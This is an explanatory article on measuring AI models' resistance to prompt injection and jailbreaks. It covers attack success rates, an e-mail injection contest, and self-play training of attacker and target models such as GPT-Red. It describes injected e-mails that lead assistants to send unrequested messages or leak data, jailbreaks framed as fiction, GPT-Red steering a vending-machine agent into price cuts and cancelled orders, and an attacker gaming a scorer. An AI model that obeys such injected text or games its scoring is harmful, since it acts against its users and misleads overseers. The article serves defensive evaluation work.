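# Tuned adversaries and fixed, faithful inputs in the evaluation of AI models

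## Two kinds of test and the quantities they estimate

Most safety tests of AI models involve giving a model inputs and counting how often it does something it should not. Some testers search for inputs that make one particular model fail, adjusting each attempt based on how the model responded to earlier ones. This kind of search is the core of red-teaming, a term from American military exercises of the 1960s in which one team played the enemy. Other testers choose a set of inputs in advance, often to resemble what the model will meet in use, and give the same set to every model. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares a benchmark to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them. Both methods usually produce a percentage, and the two percentages can be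 very different for the same model.

### An assistant that reads e-mail

Suppose an assistant built on a language model can read a user's mailbox and send messages. The user asks it to summarize the ten latest e-mails, one of which a stranger has worded to make the assistant send a message the user never asked for. This is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source meant to make a model follow instructions that its user or developer did not give. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's e-mail as one run of text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case, an e-mail attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant for which the company issued a vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711.

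The *target* is the thing under test, here the assistant together with its tools and any filters around it. The *attacker* is whoever or whatever writes the stranger's e-mail: a person, a search program, another language model. The *judge* decides whether the attack worked. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

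$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ test inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the target's response, $y$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the response shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not. Judges make mistakes, and the rate climbs when the attacker gets several tries per goal and one success is enough, a counting rule that *The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses.

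Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test environment from cases like this one. Each case pairs a user's task (such as counting the day's appointments) with an attacker's goal (such as mailing a security code to an outside address), and a placeholder in an e-mail or document marks where the attacker's text will go. The judge is a short program that checks the mailbox afterwards to see whether the forbidden message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a second language model as judge, because an injection that hijacks the assistant might also hijack the judge. Their first release had 629 pairs; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900.

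A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. AgentDojo therefore also lets testers present the attacker's goal openly as a user request, to see whether the assistant can carry it out at all.

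### Two questions about the inputs

Test inputs can differ in two separate ways, in whether they depend on the target and in whether they resemble what it receives in use. A tuned attack depends on the target because the attacker has used that target's responses to shape it, while fixed inputs are the same for every target. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because many fixed sets consist of everyday requests and some automated attacks are strings no person would type.

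Tests of e-mail assistants show that whether attacks are tuned is separate from whether they are faithful to real use. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest from December 2024 to April 2025 in which 839 participants attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. The participants tuned their attacks: they knew which defences were in use, got feedback on each submission and could try again without penalty. But like any stranger, they could only send e-mails, and they never saw the assistant's reply. Many of the successful messages read like ordinary office mail. Earlier benchmarks used fixed and less realistic attacks. Each had between 100 and 1,000, the same for every model, made from templates that hardly resemble the mail in a working inbox.

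Four common designs fall in different places on the two questions.

| Design | Do the inputs depend on the target? | Do they resemble use? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful fixed inputs | No | Yes, by construction |
| Fixed set of old attacks | Not on this target, though often on an earlier one | Varies from set to set |
| Attacker tuned to a frozen target | Yes | As far as the rules hold the attacker to what a real one could send |
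| Attacker and target trained together | Yes, on each successive version of the target | Only if the training rewards it |

A test with faithful fixed inputs would give the assistant a sample of mailboxes and user requests like the ones it will handle. If real mailboxes contain a few attack e-mails, the sample might too, but their senders would have written them to attack some other assistant.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's stored e-mails, unchanged, on models that had not been part of it. GPT-4o failed on 58%, GPT-5 mini on 47% and GPT-5 on 22.8%. These figures measure how well attacks on one model carry over to another, so GPT-5's lower rate does not show how it would fare against someone who spent a month working on GPT-5. In a related experiment in the same paper, a language model wrote 500 new attacks from a catalogue of the contest's techniques, again with no feedback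 from the targets. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and colleagues present those rates as evidence that the techniques can be reused, and explicitly not as either model's maximum vulnerability.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) go further and call tests with unadapted attacks "of very limited utility" for judging a defence. They argue that developers tuned every existing attack against existing defences, so an attack's failure against a new defence may show only that the attack no longer fits. This is a fair objection to a claim of robustness, but it has less force when replayed attacks succeed. A 58% failure rate on replayed attacks is evidence of a weakness in GPT-4o, however the attacks were developed.

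In the contest, teams tuned their attacks to a model and defence that the organisers kept frozen while the teams worked. Between the two phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and invited new attacks. Joint training automates this exchange by rewarding an attacker model for causing failures and the target for resisting them. The attacks adapt as the target changes, unlike a static list of harmful training prompts.

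### Three rates from the same attacks

Suppose a tester knows how often each of several attacks works on each of several tasks. The tester can combine these results into a single rate in more than one sensible way.

Suppose there are $n$ tasks, each consisting of a user's request and an attacker's goal. A language model's responses can vary from run to run, so let $p(a,t)$ be the probability that the target fails when attack $a$ is used on task $t$. Let $w(a)$ be the share of attackers who use attack $a$, with the shares adding up to 1.

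The *average rate* is the failure rate over a fixed distribution of attacks:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \sum_a w(a)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p(a,t).$$

The *best-single-attack rate* is what an attacker gets by finding the one attack with the highest overall success and using it everywhere:

$$F_{\text{single}} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_t p(a,t).$$

The *per-task-best rate* is what an attacker gets by choosing the most effective attack for each task separately:

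$$F_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \max_a p(a,t).$$

Each of these is an *estimand*, the quantity that a score is meant to estimate. Other papers draw the same distinctions under different names. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) has one symbol for a model's expected error when the defender knows how often attackers choose each attack, and another for its error under the worst attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a vulnerability index that averages over both inputs and attacks, and notes that ASR estimates the index only for the family of attacks that the tester ran. Debenedetti and colleagues assess a collection of attacks per task, counting a case as lost if any attack in the collection succeeds on it.

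In the e-mail case, the three rates describe different kinds of sender. $F_{\text{avg}}$ describes a group of senders with known habits, none of whom picks a method by studying results. $F_{\text{single}}$ applies to a sender who must choose one style of message before knowing who will open it or what the user will ask. $F_{\text{task}}$ applies to a sender who knows the task and can practice, perhaps on a private copy of the assistant. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends the per-task calculation, under the name "attack bundling", and lists conditions under which a real attacker could not carry it out, such as when the service bans accounts that appear to be trying out attacks or the attacker learns the task too late to test many options. Most senders of hostile e-mail probably fall between $F_{\text{single}}$ and $F_{\text{task}}$, since they know their own goal but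 not the user's next request.

The three rates always come in the same order:

$$F_{\text{avg}} \le F_{\text{single}} \le F_{\text{task}}.$$

$F_{\text{avg}}$ is a weighted average of the attacks' overall success rates, so it cannot exceed the largest of those rates, which is $F_{\text{single}}$. $F_{\text{single}}$ cannot exceed $F_{\text{task}}$, because an attacker who chooses task by task can use the attack that achieves $F_{\text{single}}$ on every task, and can do better by switching wherever another attack works more often. $F_{\text{single}}$ and $F_{\text{task}}$ are equal only when one attack is at least as good as all the others on every task.

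The ordering assumes that the tasks, attacks and judge stay the same throughout, and that the shares $w(a)$ are the same for every task. A stored collection can break the second assumption. If each old attack is paired with the task its author wrote it for, the average over the collection may exceed the best single attack's rate, though it still cannot exceed $F_{\text{task}}$.

An attacker who chooses the best attack for each task can succeed far more often than any single attack does. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with $n$ attacks and $n$ tasks, where each attack succeeds on exactly one task, and no two succeed on the same one. Every attack then has a success rate of $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, while an attacker who chooses by task always succeeds. The gap is usually smaller in practice. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four general-purpose injections and found that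 choosing the best one for each task raised the success rate by another 10% over the strongest of the four. Carlini and colleagues remark that the success rate of the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-example rate, but they still advise testers to report the per-example rate.

### One model, four numbers

Take three attacks and four tasks, with these probabilities that the assistant sends the forbidden e-mail:

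| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Best for the task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

If attackers use A, B and C equally often, the average success rate is $(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.175)/3$, or about 0.21. The best single attack is A, at 0.25. An attacker who picks the best attack for each task succeeds at a rate of $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1)/4 = 0.60$.

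Suppose also that the assistant sends an unrequested message one time in a hundred when it handles ordinary mail and there is no attacker. The assistant then has failure rates of 0.01, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.60, and its developer could truthfully publish any of them.

The rates also respond differently to a change in the test. If the tester adds a fourth attack that never works, the average over equally common attacks drops from 0.21 to about 0.16 even though the assistant is unchanged, while 0.25 and 0.60 stay the same. Goodfellow objects on these grounds to long tables of attacks offered as proof of a strong defence, because a real attacker will use the attack that works and ignore the rest. The gap between 0.25 and 0.60 depends on what the tester counts as one attack. A program that chooses among A, B and C by task is, from the outside, a single attack with a success rate of 0.60.

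### Frequency, or what an opponent can do

The 0.01 and the 0.21 are the assistant's failure rates on ordinary mail and on a mix of attacks, each arriving in given proportions. A tester can estimate each rate by sampling a few hundred cases and taking the mean, and can combine the two if the proportions of ordinary mail and attacks are known. If one e-mail in a thousand is an attack from the equal mix, a thousand e-mails bring about 10.2 failures, against 10.0 with no attacks. Somebody planning for everyday errors could nearly ignore the attacks. But the 0.21 depends on the mix, and it no longer applies if attackers learn that A works best and drop the others.

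The 0.25 and the 0.60 describe what an opponent can achieve, which cannot be measured by sampling ordinary inputs. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system that fails once in a billion random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure in a million trials, yet an adversary who searches for the failure may find it. Testing known attacks is not enough either, because the opponent's true maximum covers every possible attack, and three attacks give only a lower bound on it. A fourth attack that always worked on task 4, where A and C succeed at a rate of 0.1, would raise the per-task-best rate from 0.60 to 0.825. The 0.60 also assumes that the attacker faces each task equally often. An attacker who could wait for task 1 would succeed nine times in ten.

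A rate of this sort needs a threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and the attack budget (how many attempts, how much computation and how much time). The contest shows how much the rate depends on these conditions. Of 370,724 submissions in its main phase, fewer than 1% got past the defences and made the assistant send the right message. In one of its four scenarios, where the attacker had to extract a profit figure from another e-mail, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind a text classifier eventually succeeded, as did 17% of those facing all the defences at once. Across both models in the contest, successful teams in that scenario had sent an average of about 55 messages before their first success against the classifier, and about 535 when a language model did the screening. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that the share of successful submissions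 depends partly on where teams chose to spend their effort, and prefer to count teams. The teams behind the 60% figure had a description of the defence, a prize to win and as many free attempts as they wanted.

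## Training an attacker and a target against each other

Training an attacker and a target together can repeat the e-mail contest's exchange of attacks and stronger defences thousands of times. Researchers call this co-training, co-evolution or self-play. The term "self-play" comes from programs that improved at games such as chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's behaviour and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

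In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on a limited set of attacks soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI described in July 2026. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest yet published for safety.

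### One round of training

At the start of each round, a program draws a task, with its files and tools, from a large pool and picks one of several target models to carry it out. Most of the tasks began as ordinary training exercises in browsing, office work or programming, and OpenAI converted them by leaving a part for an attacker to fill in. For example, the user might ask an e-mail assistant to summarize the inbox, and the attacker might write the body of one message.

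The program also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send private data to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest request and the original text at the place where its attack will go. To practise, it saves a draft and submits it to a tool that inserts the draft, runs the target and returns the results. These can include a record of what the target did, the probabilities the target assigned to its own words, and comments from judge models. The attacker revises and tries again, within a limited number of queries, and it can write code to test many variants at once. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker without this training succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each query than when it used the same number of queries for independent attempts.

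When the attacker submits a final version, the program discards the practice runs and checks whether the attack is allowed. An attack that breaks the rules scores zero. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack into the gap, and the target continues its task from there. The program then scores and updates both models.

The rules represent the limits on a real attacker. GPT-Red may change either a single tool result, such as a search hit or an e-mail, or a few unprivileged files. It may not change a file that holds the user's standing instructions. Programs and language models check the attack's position and sometimes its length and format. For jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give help it should refuse, the checks also reject conversations that no user would plausibly hold, and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

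Without good checks, the attacker learns to exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of making the target misbehave. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the target's instructions forbid Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counts Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and records a success, although most people would say the target had done nothing wrong. They describe such tricks as common.

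Even with the checks, GPT-Red has better access than a stranger would. The contest's participants never saw the assistant's replies, while GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the target did. The text it inserts may be something a stranger could send, but a stranger would have a harder time finding it.

The two models' scores are usually not exact opposites. The attacker scores if its attack was allowed and achieved the goal, while the target scores only if it ignores the attack and also finishes the user's task. If the target stops work when it meets a suspicious e-mail, both models fail. With exactly opposite scores, the target could get a perfect record by never doing anything. Wallace and colleagues do often use opposite scores for simpler tasks in which a message is meant to make the target break a developer's rule, since keeping the rule is most of the target's job there.

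### The equilibrium argument

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training has a safe end point. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a seed prompt to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. As target, it answers the rewritten prompt without access to the attacker's private reasoning. A classifier then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The target is rewarded for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the target does the opposite. Two smaller rewards are given for keeping to a set format and, for the attacker, preserving the intent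 of the seed.

The argument for safety concerns a simplified game. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ the target's response and $r(x,z)$ a score between $-1$ and $1$. An unsafe response scores $-1$, and a safe one scores zero or more. The attacker chooses a strategy $\pi_A$ for writing prompts and the target a strategy $\pi_D$ for answering them, with opposite aims:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;z\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,z)\big].$$

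A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and target are at an equilibrium, the target responds safely to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses.

Suppose the pair is at an equilibrium and the target gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time and hold the average score at $-1$, the lowest possible. At an equilibrium the attacker is doing as well as it can, so the average must already be $-1$. But then the target could do better by refusing everything, which scores at least zero, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

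The theorem assumes that the target can always refuse, that refusing never scores below zero, and that the attacker can send any prompt. "Safe" means safe according to the scoring model, so an unsafe response that the model scores as safe still satisfies the theorem.

The proof also assumes that the target gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models normally sample their responses at random. For a target that samples, the same reasoning shows only that its *average* score on each prompt is at least zero. A target that fails on $x_0$ half the time and gets full marks the other half averages exactly zero. If the attacker can already hold the average score to zero with another prompt, it gains nothing by switching to $x_0$, so the target can be at equilibrium while failing on $x_0$ half the time.

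The theorem is also difficult to apply to the system that Liu and colleagues trained. They treat its extra rewards as constraints: the attacker must still be able to produce harmless prompts, and the target must not refuse them. They write that the theorem then applies unchanged, but a guarantee for the constrained game would need a different proof. The existing proof relies on a target that refuses everything, which the second constraint forbids, and on an attacker that sends one prompt forever, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

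Liu and colleagues point out that, even in the simplified game, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. Their runs stopped after 200 steps. Confirming that a trained pair was at equilibrium would require showing that no other prompt would serve the attacker better, an open-ended search that a test with known attacks cannot finish. Their results also show that the models had not reached equilibrium. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks. X-Teaming, an attack method that plans over several turns and adjusts to the replies, succeeded against it 66% of the time, down from 76% before training.

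### Self-play against training on fixed attacks

Self-play can still be worth doing if it works better than training the target alone on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the two, starting both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They ran each with and without added ordinary question-and-answer examples that the starting model had written. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2, which has a judge compare a model's answers with GPT-4o's and corrects for length. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that drew a harmful response.

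| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Wins against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Target only, fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Target only, plus ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Without the ordinary examples, self-play was clearly safer than training on fixed attacks on all three collections, but both methods greatly reduced the model's general helpfulness. Adding ordinary examples restored it, and with self-play raised it slightly above its starting level, but the failure rate on WildJailbreak rose by ten points and self-play lost its advantage on DAN. The 38.1% is therefore a result of the mixture, and most users would find the model with the lowest failure rates noticeably worse.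 Not every model recovered its helpfulness. With the same mixture, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters went from 24.7% to 21.4%.

Some loss of this kind seems hard to avoid, and it can be much worse. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival method of adversarial training, LLM-LAT, on the Llama model. It removed nearly all harmful responses, so the resulting model would have looked like the best in the study on attack success rate alone. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

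### How attackers lose their range

An equilibrium would need an attacker that can find any weakness, but trained attackers tend to settle on a few methods. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Including many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to probe each one for its particular weakness.

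Suppose each of three targets has a different weak point, and an attack on the right weak point works 80% of the time while any other attack works 10% of the time. An attacker trained only against the first target does best by always using the attack that works best on that target. Against all three targets in equal numbers, that attack has an average success rate of $(0.8+0.1+0.1)/3$, or about 33%, while an attacker that first identifies its target can reach 80%.

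Wallace and colleagues checked for this behaviour in an early version of GPT-Red, which they had trained against nine frozen targets. They replayed the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had tailored them to individual targets.

A target that keeps changing may also make attacks more varied, because an attack stops earning rewards once the target has learned to resist it. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a frozen target and another by self-play, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker trained against the frozen target, while no tactic exceeded 30% for the one trained by self-play.

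*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method that trains an attacker and a target as separate models in alternation, freezing one for ten steps while the other learns. Half of the target's training consists of harmless requests, with a reward for helpful answers, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The attacker gets some training beforehand, because otherwise the target soon dominates, since refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The resulting attacks worked well and carried over to unfamiliar models, but even against a changing target the attacker drifted towards a narrow set of framings, usually presenting a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

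Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words from becoming too predictable. To compare them, they trained three attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1 and drew eight attacks from each for every harmful goal. One remedy changed almost nothing, while the other raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. When the researchers read the attacks, they found documentaries, screenplays and training courses alongside the novels, but every attack wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. They conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse, since it reinforces whatever framing works and gives no credit for finding another.

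That result is a reason for caution about *TriPlay-RL*, a system by Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) that trains an attacker, a target and a judge in turn. The attacker loses reward when a new attack resembles its earlier successes, and it must work against several target models. Tan and colleagues report that its attacks stayed varied. However, the penalty depends on overlap in wording and closeness in meaning, and the attacker can reduce both while using the same underlying tactic.

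A narrow attacker can also limit which attacks the target learns to resist. Training cut the failure rate of AdvGRPO's best target, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest and from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared in the wild, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference. They also used no training beyond the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, because more training risked overfitting the target to that attacker.

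Comparisons between these systems are still rough. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' table, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Self-RedTeam fails on 36.6% of DAN attacks. Liu and colleagues report 22.2% for a model of the same size and starting point. The higher figure comes from a third team's paper, and the teams may have tested different versions.

### Why the success rate in training does not show progress

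The attack success rate recorded during training is appealing because it requires no extra measurement. In one of OpenAI's smaller self-play runs, it rose and dipped repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues interpret each dip as the target learning to resist an attack, after which the attacker moves on to a new one. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curve would look similar if the two models were cycling through the same attacks and defences.

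A rate of this kind depends on two sides that are both changing. If it stays at 50%, both sides may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. Biologists call this general situation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In TriPlay-RL the judge is changing too, so the rate could shift even if the attacks and responses don't.

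To see what the rate leaves out, suppose a developer saves a copy of both models at three points in training and tests every attacker against every target. The tables below show the attack success rates for two possible results. A training log would record only the diagonal entries.

*Both sides improve*

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
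| Attacker 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Both sides go in circles*

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The training log shows 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in both cases. In the first table, the numbers rise down every column, so each new attacker is stronger against every target. They also fall along every row, so each new target is harder for every attacker to break. The targets' failure rates, averaged over all three attackers, are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.27 in the first table and 0.5 for every target in the second.

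The second pattern could arise if there were three styles of attack and the target kept losing its resistance to one of them. Target 2 has learned to resist attacker 1. Target 3 has learned to resist attacker 2 but has lost the resistance to attacker 1. The oldest attack succeeds against the newest target 90% of the time.

Comparing each model with the opponent just before it is even more misleading, because it makes the pair going in circles appear to learn faster. In the second table, which shows that pair, each new attacker beats the previous target 90% of the time, and each new target holds the previous attacker to 10%. In the first table, the figures are 60% and 20%.

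The opposite mistake is to read too much into one side's easy wins in training. When Liu and colleagues trained a target alone on fixed attacks, it quickly reached a nearly perfect record against them. It also refused harmful prompts more reliably during training than the self-play target did, but it usually did worse than that target on the outside collections.

### Opponents from the past and from outside

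The usual remedy is to keep one side fixed. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) proposed this for simulations of evolution, where researchers had been plotting each generation's success against opponents that were also evolving. Its method takes the best individual from each generation and, after the run, tests it against the best opponents from earlier generations. Continued success against old opponents indicates a lasting improvement, while losses to opponents that an ancestor had already beaten indicate a cycle.

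A model that beats all its past opponents could still lose to a new one. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against past ones, and global progress, against new ones. They also report that competitive evolution in simulation most often produces a cycle in which similar strategies repeatedly disappear and return.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) trains programs against past opponents and tests them against outside ones. The programs play Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. A language model writes and alters the programs, and the system keeps those that do well. In the first round, the system evolves a program to defeat one opponent. In each later round, it evolves a new program to defeat all the previous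 winners together, and those winners stay unchanged. An old trick that the latest winner can no longer counter may therefore not be enough, because an earlier winner may counter it.

Together, specialists from single rounds defeated or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one specialist defeated only about 28%. This resembles the gap between an attacker who can pick the best attack for each task and one who must use the same attack everywhere. Programs produced after more rounds did well against a wider range of human-written programs they had never faced, but programs from separate runs behaved more and more alike. Core War has the advantage that its simulator determines the winner. A contest between language models needs a judge, and testing against outside opponents does not correct the judge's mistakes.

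Tan and colleagues built on work in which one model sets mathematics problems and another solves them. They also tested the attacker and the target separately. For the attacker, they had successive versions disguise 1,125 requests and sent the results to models that were not being trained, with GPT-5.2 as an outside judge. The largest attacker's success rate rose from 13% to 32% against one model and from about 22% to 68% against another. They tested the largest target on two public collections of attacks, and its failure rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Because one side stayed the same in every comparison, the differences reflect real changes in the other. However, the models used to test the attacker came from the Qwen and Llama families, which had also supplied opponents during training.

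Wallace and colleagues ran a version of the cross-generation test on a task in which the attacker tries to make the target break a higher-ranking instruction. They saved both models at many points in training and tested the attackers against earlier and later targets. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking all of the targets. This is the pattern down the columns of the first table, and it rules out a simple cycle on the attacker's side in that run. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target.

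The result is weaker evidence about the targets, whose progress would appear along the rows. Wallace and colleagues measured that progress separately, on tests kept out of training. The target's resistance to this kind of attack rose fairly steadily during self-play and ended higher than it did with either of two attackers that did not learn. Both findings come from smaller experiments that OpenAI ran to study the method, so they are better evidence for the design of GPT-Red than for the performance of the final model.

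GPT-Red also succeeded outside the training loop. In one trial, it attacked an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In another trial, on ten data-theft tasks held out from its training, GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5, using the same tools, had stopped making progress.

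### Testing GPT-5.6 with the attacker that helped train it

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, then used it again to test the trained model. The main test repeated the setting of a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, with scenarios that neither model had trained on. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so these were tuned attacks. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any of the earlier models in the comparison, which went back to GPT-5.3.

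The 4% is an average over attempts, so it could reflect quite different levels of risk. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, since $1-0.96^{20}\approx 0.56$. If all the successes fell in a few weak scenarios, extra attempts would add little. Wallace and colleagues also mention that the test left out the further protections around the model in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker should do worse.

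If GPT-Red has a low success rate against GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 may have become hard to attack in general, or it may have learned to recognise the way GPT-Red attacks. Training could produce either result, because it rewarded GPT-5.6 for resisting the attacks GPT-Red tended to write. The second explanation is a serious possibility because trained attackers readily start repeating the same kinds of attack, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cut their own training short because of this danger.

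GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6, so part of the drop from earlier models might reflect the attacker's lack of practice on the new one. However, it could query GPT-5.6 during the test, which would have made up for some of this. Older models had also had some training of this kind, because OpenAI had been using predecessors of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2.

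Tests on held-out data address some of these doubts. To check whether GPT-5.6 had just memorised particular attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a target model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. To check whether it had just learned particular situations, they held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with elevated access to tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the set where it did best.

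GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and almost half of the stored attacks, depending on the held-out set. Its failure rate was below 4% in the competition setting, even though GPT-Red could tune its attacks there. The two results do not conflict, because the sets differ in their scenarios and the researchers had picked the stored attacks for strength from ones that had already succeeded. Wallace and colleagues add that errors and ambiguities in the scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Still, a reader who saw only the competition figure would think GPT-5.6 much more resistant to attack than would a reader who saw only the held-out results.

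Neither of these measures makes the test independent of GPT-Red's style of attack. To do that, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written in the 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a human check found that the one recorded success was a grading error. Because GPT-Red played no part in creating these attacks, the result is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than GPT-Red's attacks. But the people who wrote them were targeting older models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6, so the usual doubt about replayed attacks applies.

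The results are similar for direct attacks, where the hostile text arrives in a chat message. On one set, in which the text imitates the target's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red is known to use this type of attack often. Of the six sets compared, five came from OpenAI's automated attackers and one from an external game played by people.

The tests therefore included an attacker that tuned its attacks to GPT-5.6 but had helped to train it, and independent people whose attacks were not tuned to it. No independent attacker attacked GPT-5.6 directly. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. An outside team with access to the finished model would have most reason to start in those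 areas.

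## Testing a finished model with attacks tuned to it

When a team tests a finished model, the model stays fixed and only the attacker adapts. A rising attack success rate therefore means that the attacks are improving, whereas in joint training the rate could also rise because the model has changed.

### How the search works

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios for such tests. In one, the target advises a conference on which papers to accept, and the attacker writes a rebuttal for a paper whose review scores are too low. The attacker succeeds if the target recommends accepting the paper.

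The attacker is a language model. In each round, a program gives it the goal and a record of its earlier rebuttals, the target's replies and the judge's scores. The attacker writes a new rebuttal, and the program inserts it into the target's prompt and collects the answer. The target has no record of earlier rounds. The search stops at the first success or after 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues call each search a battle, and their ASR is the share of battles that the attacker wins.

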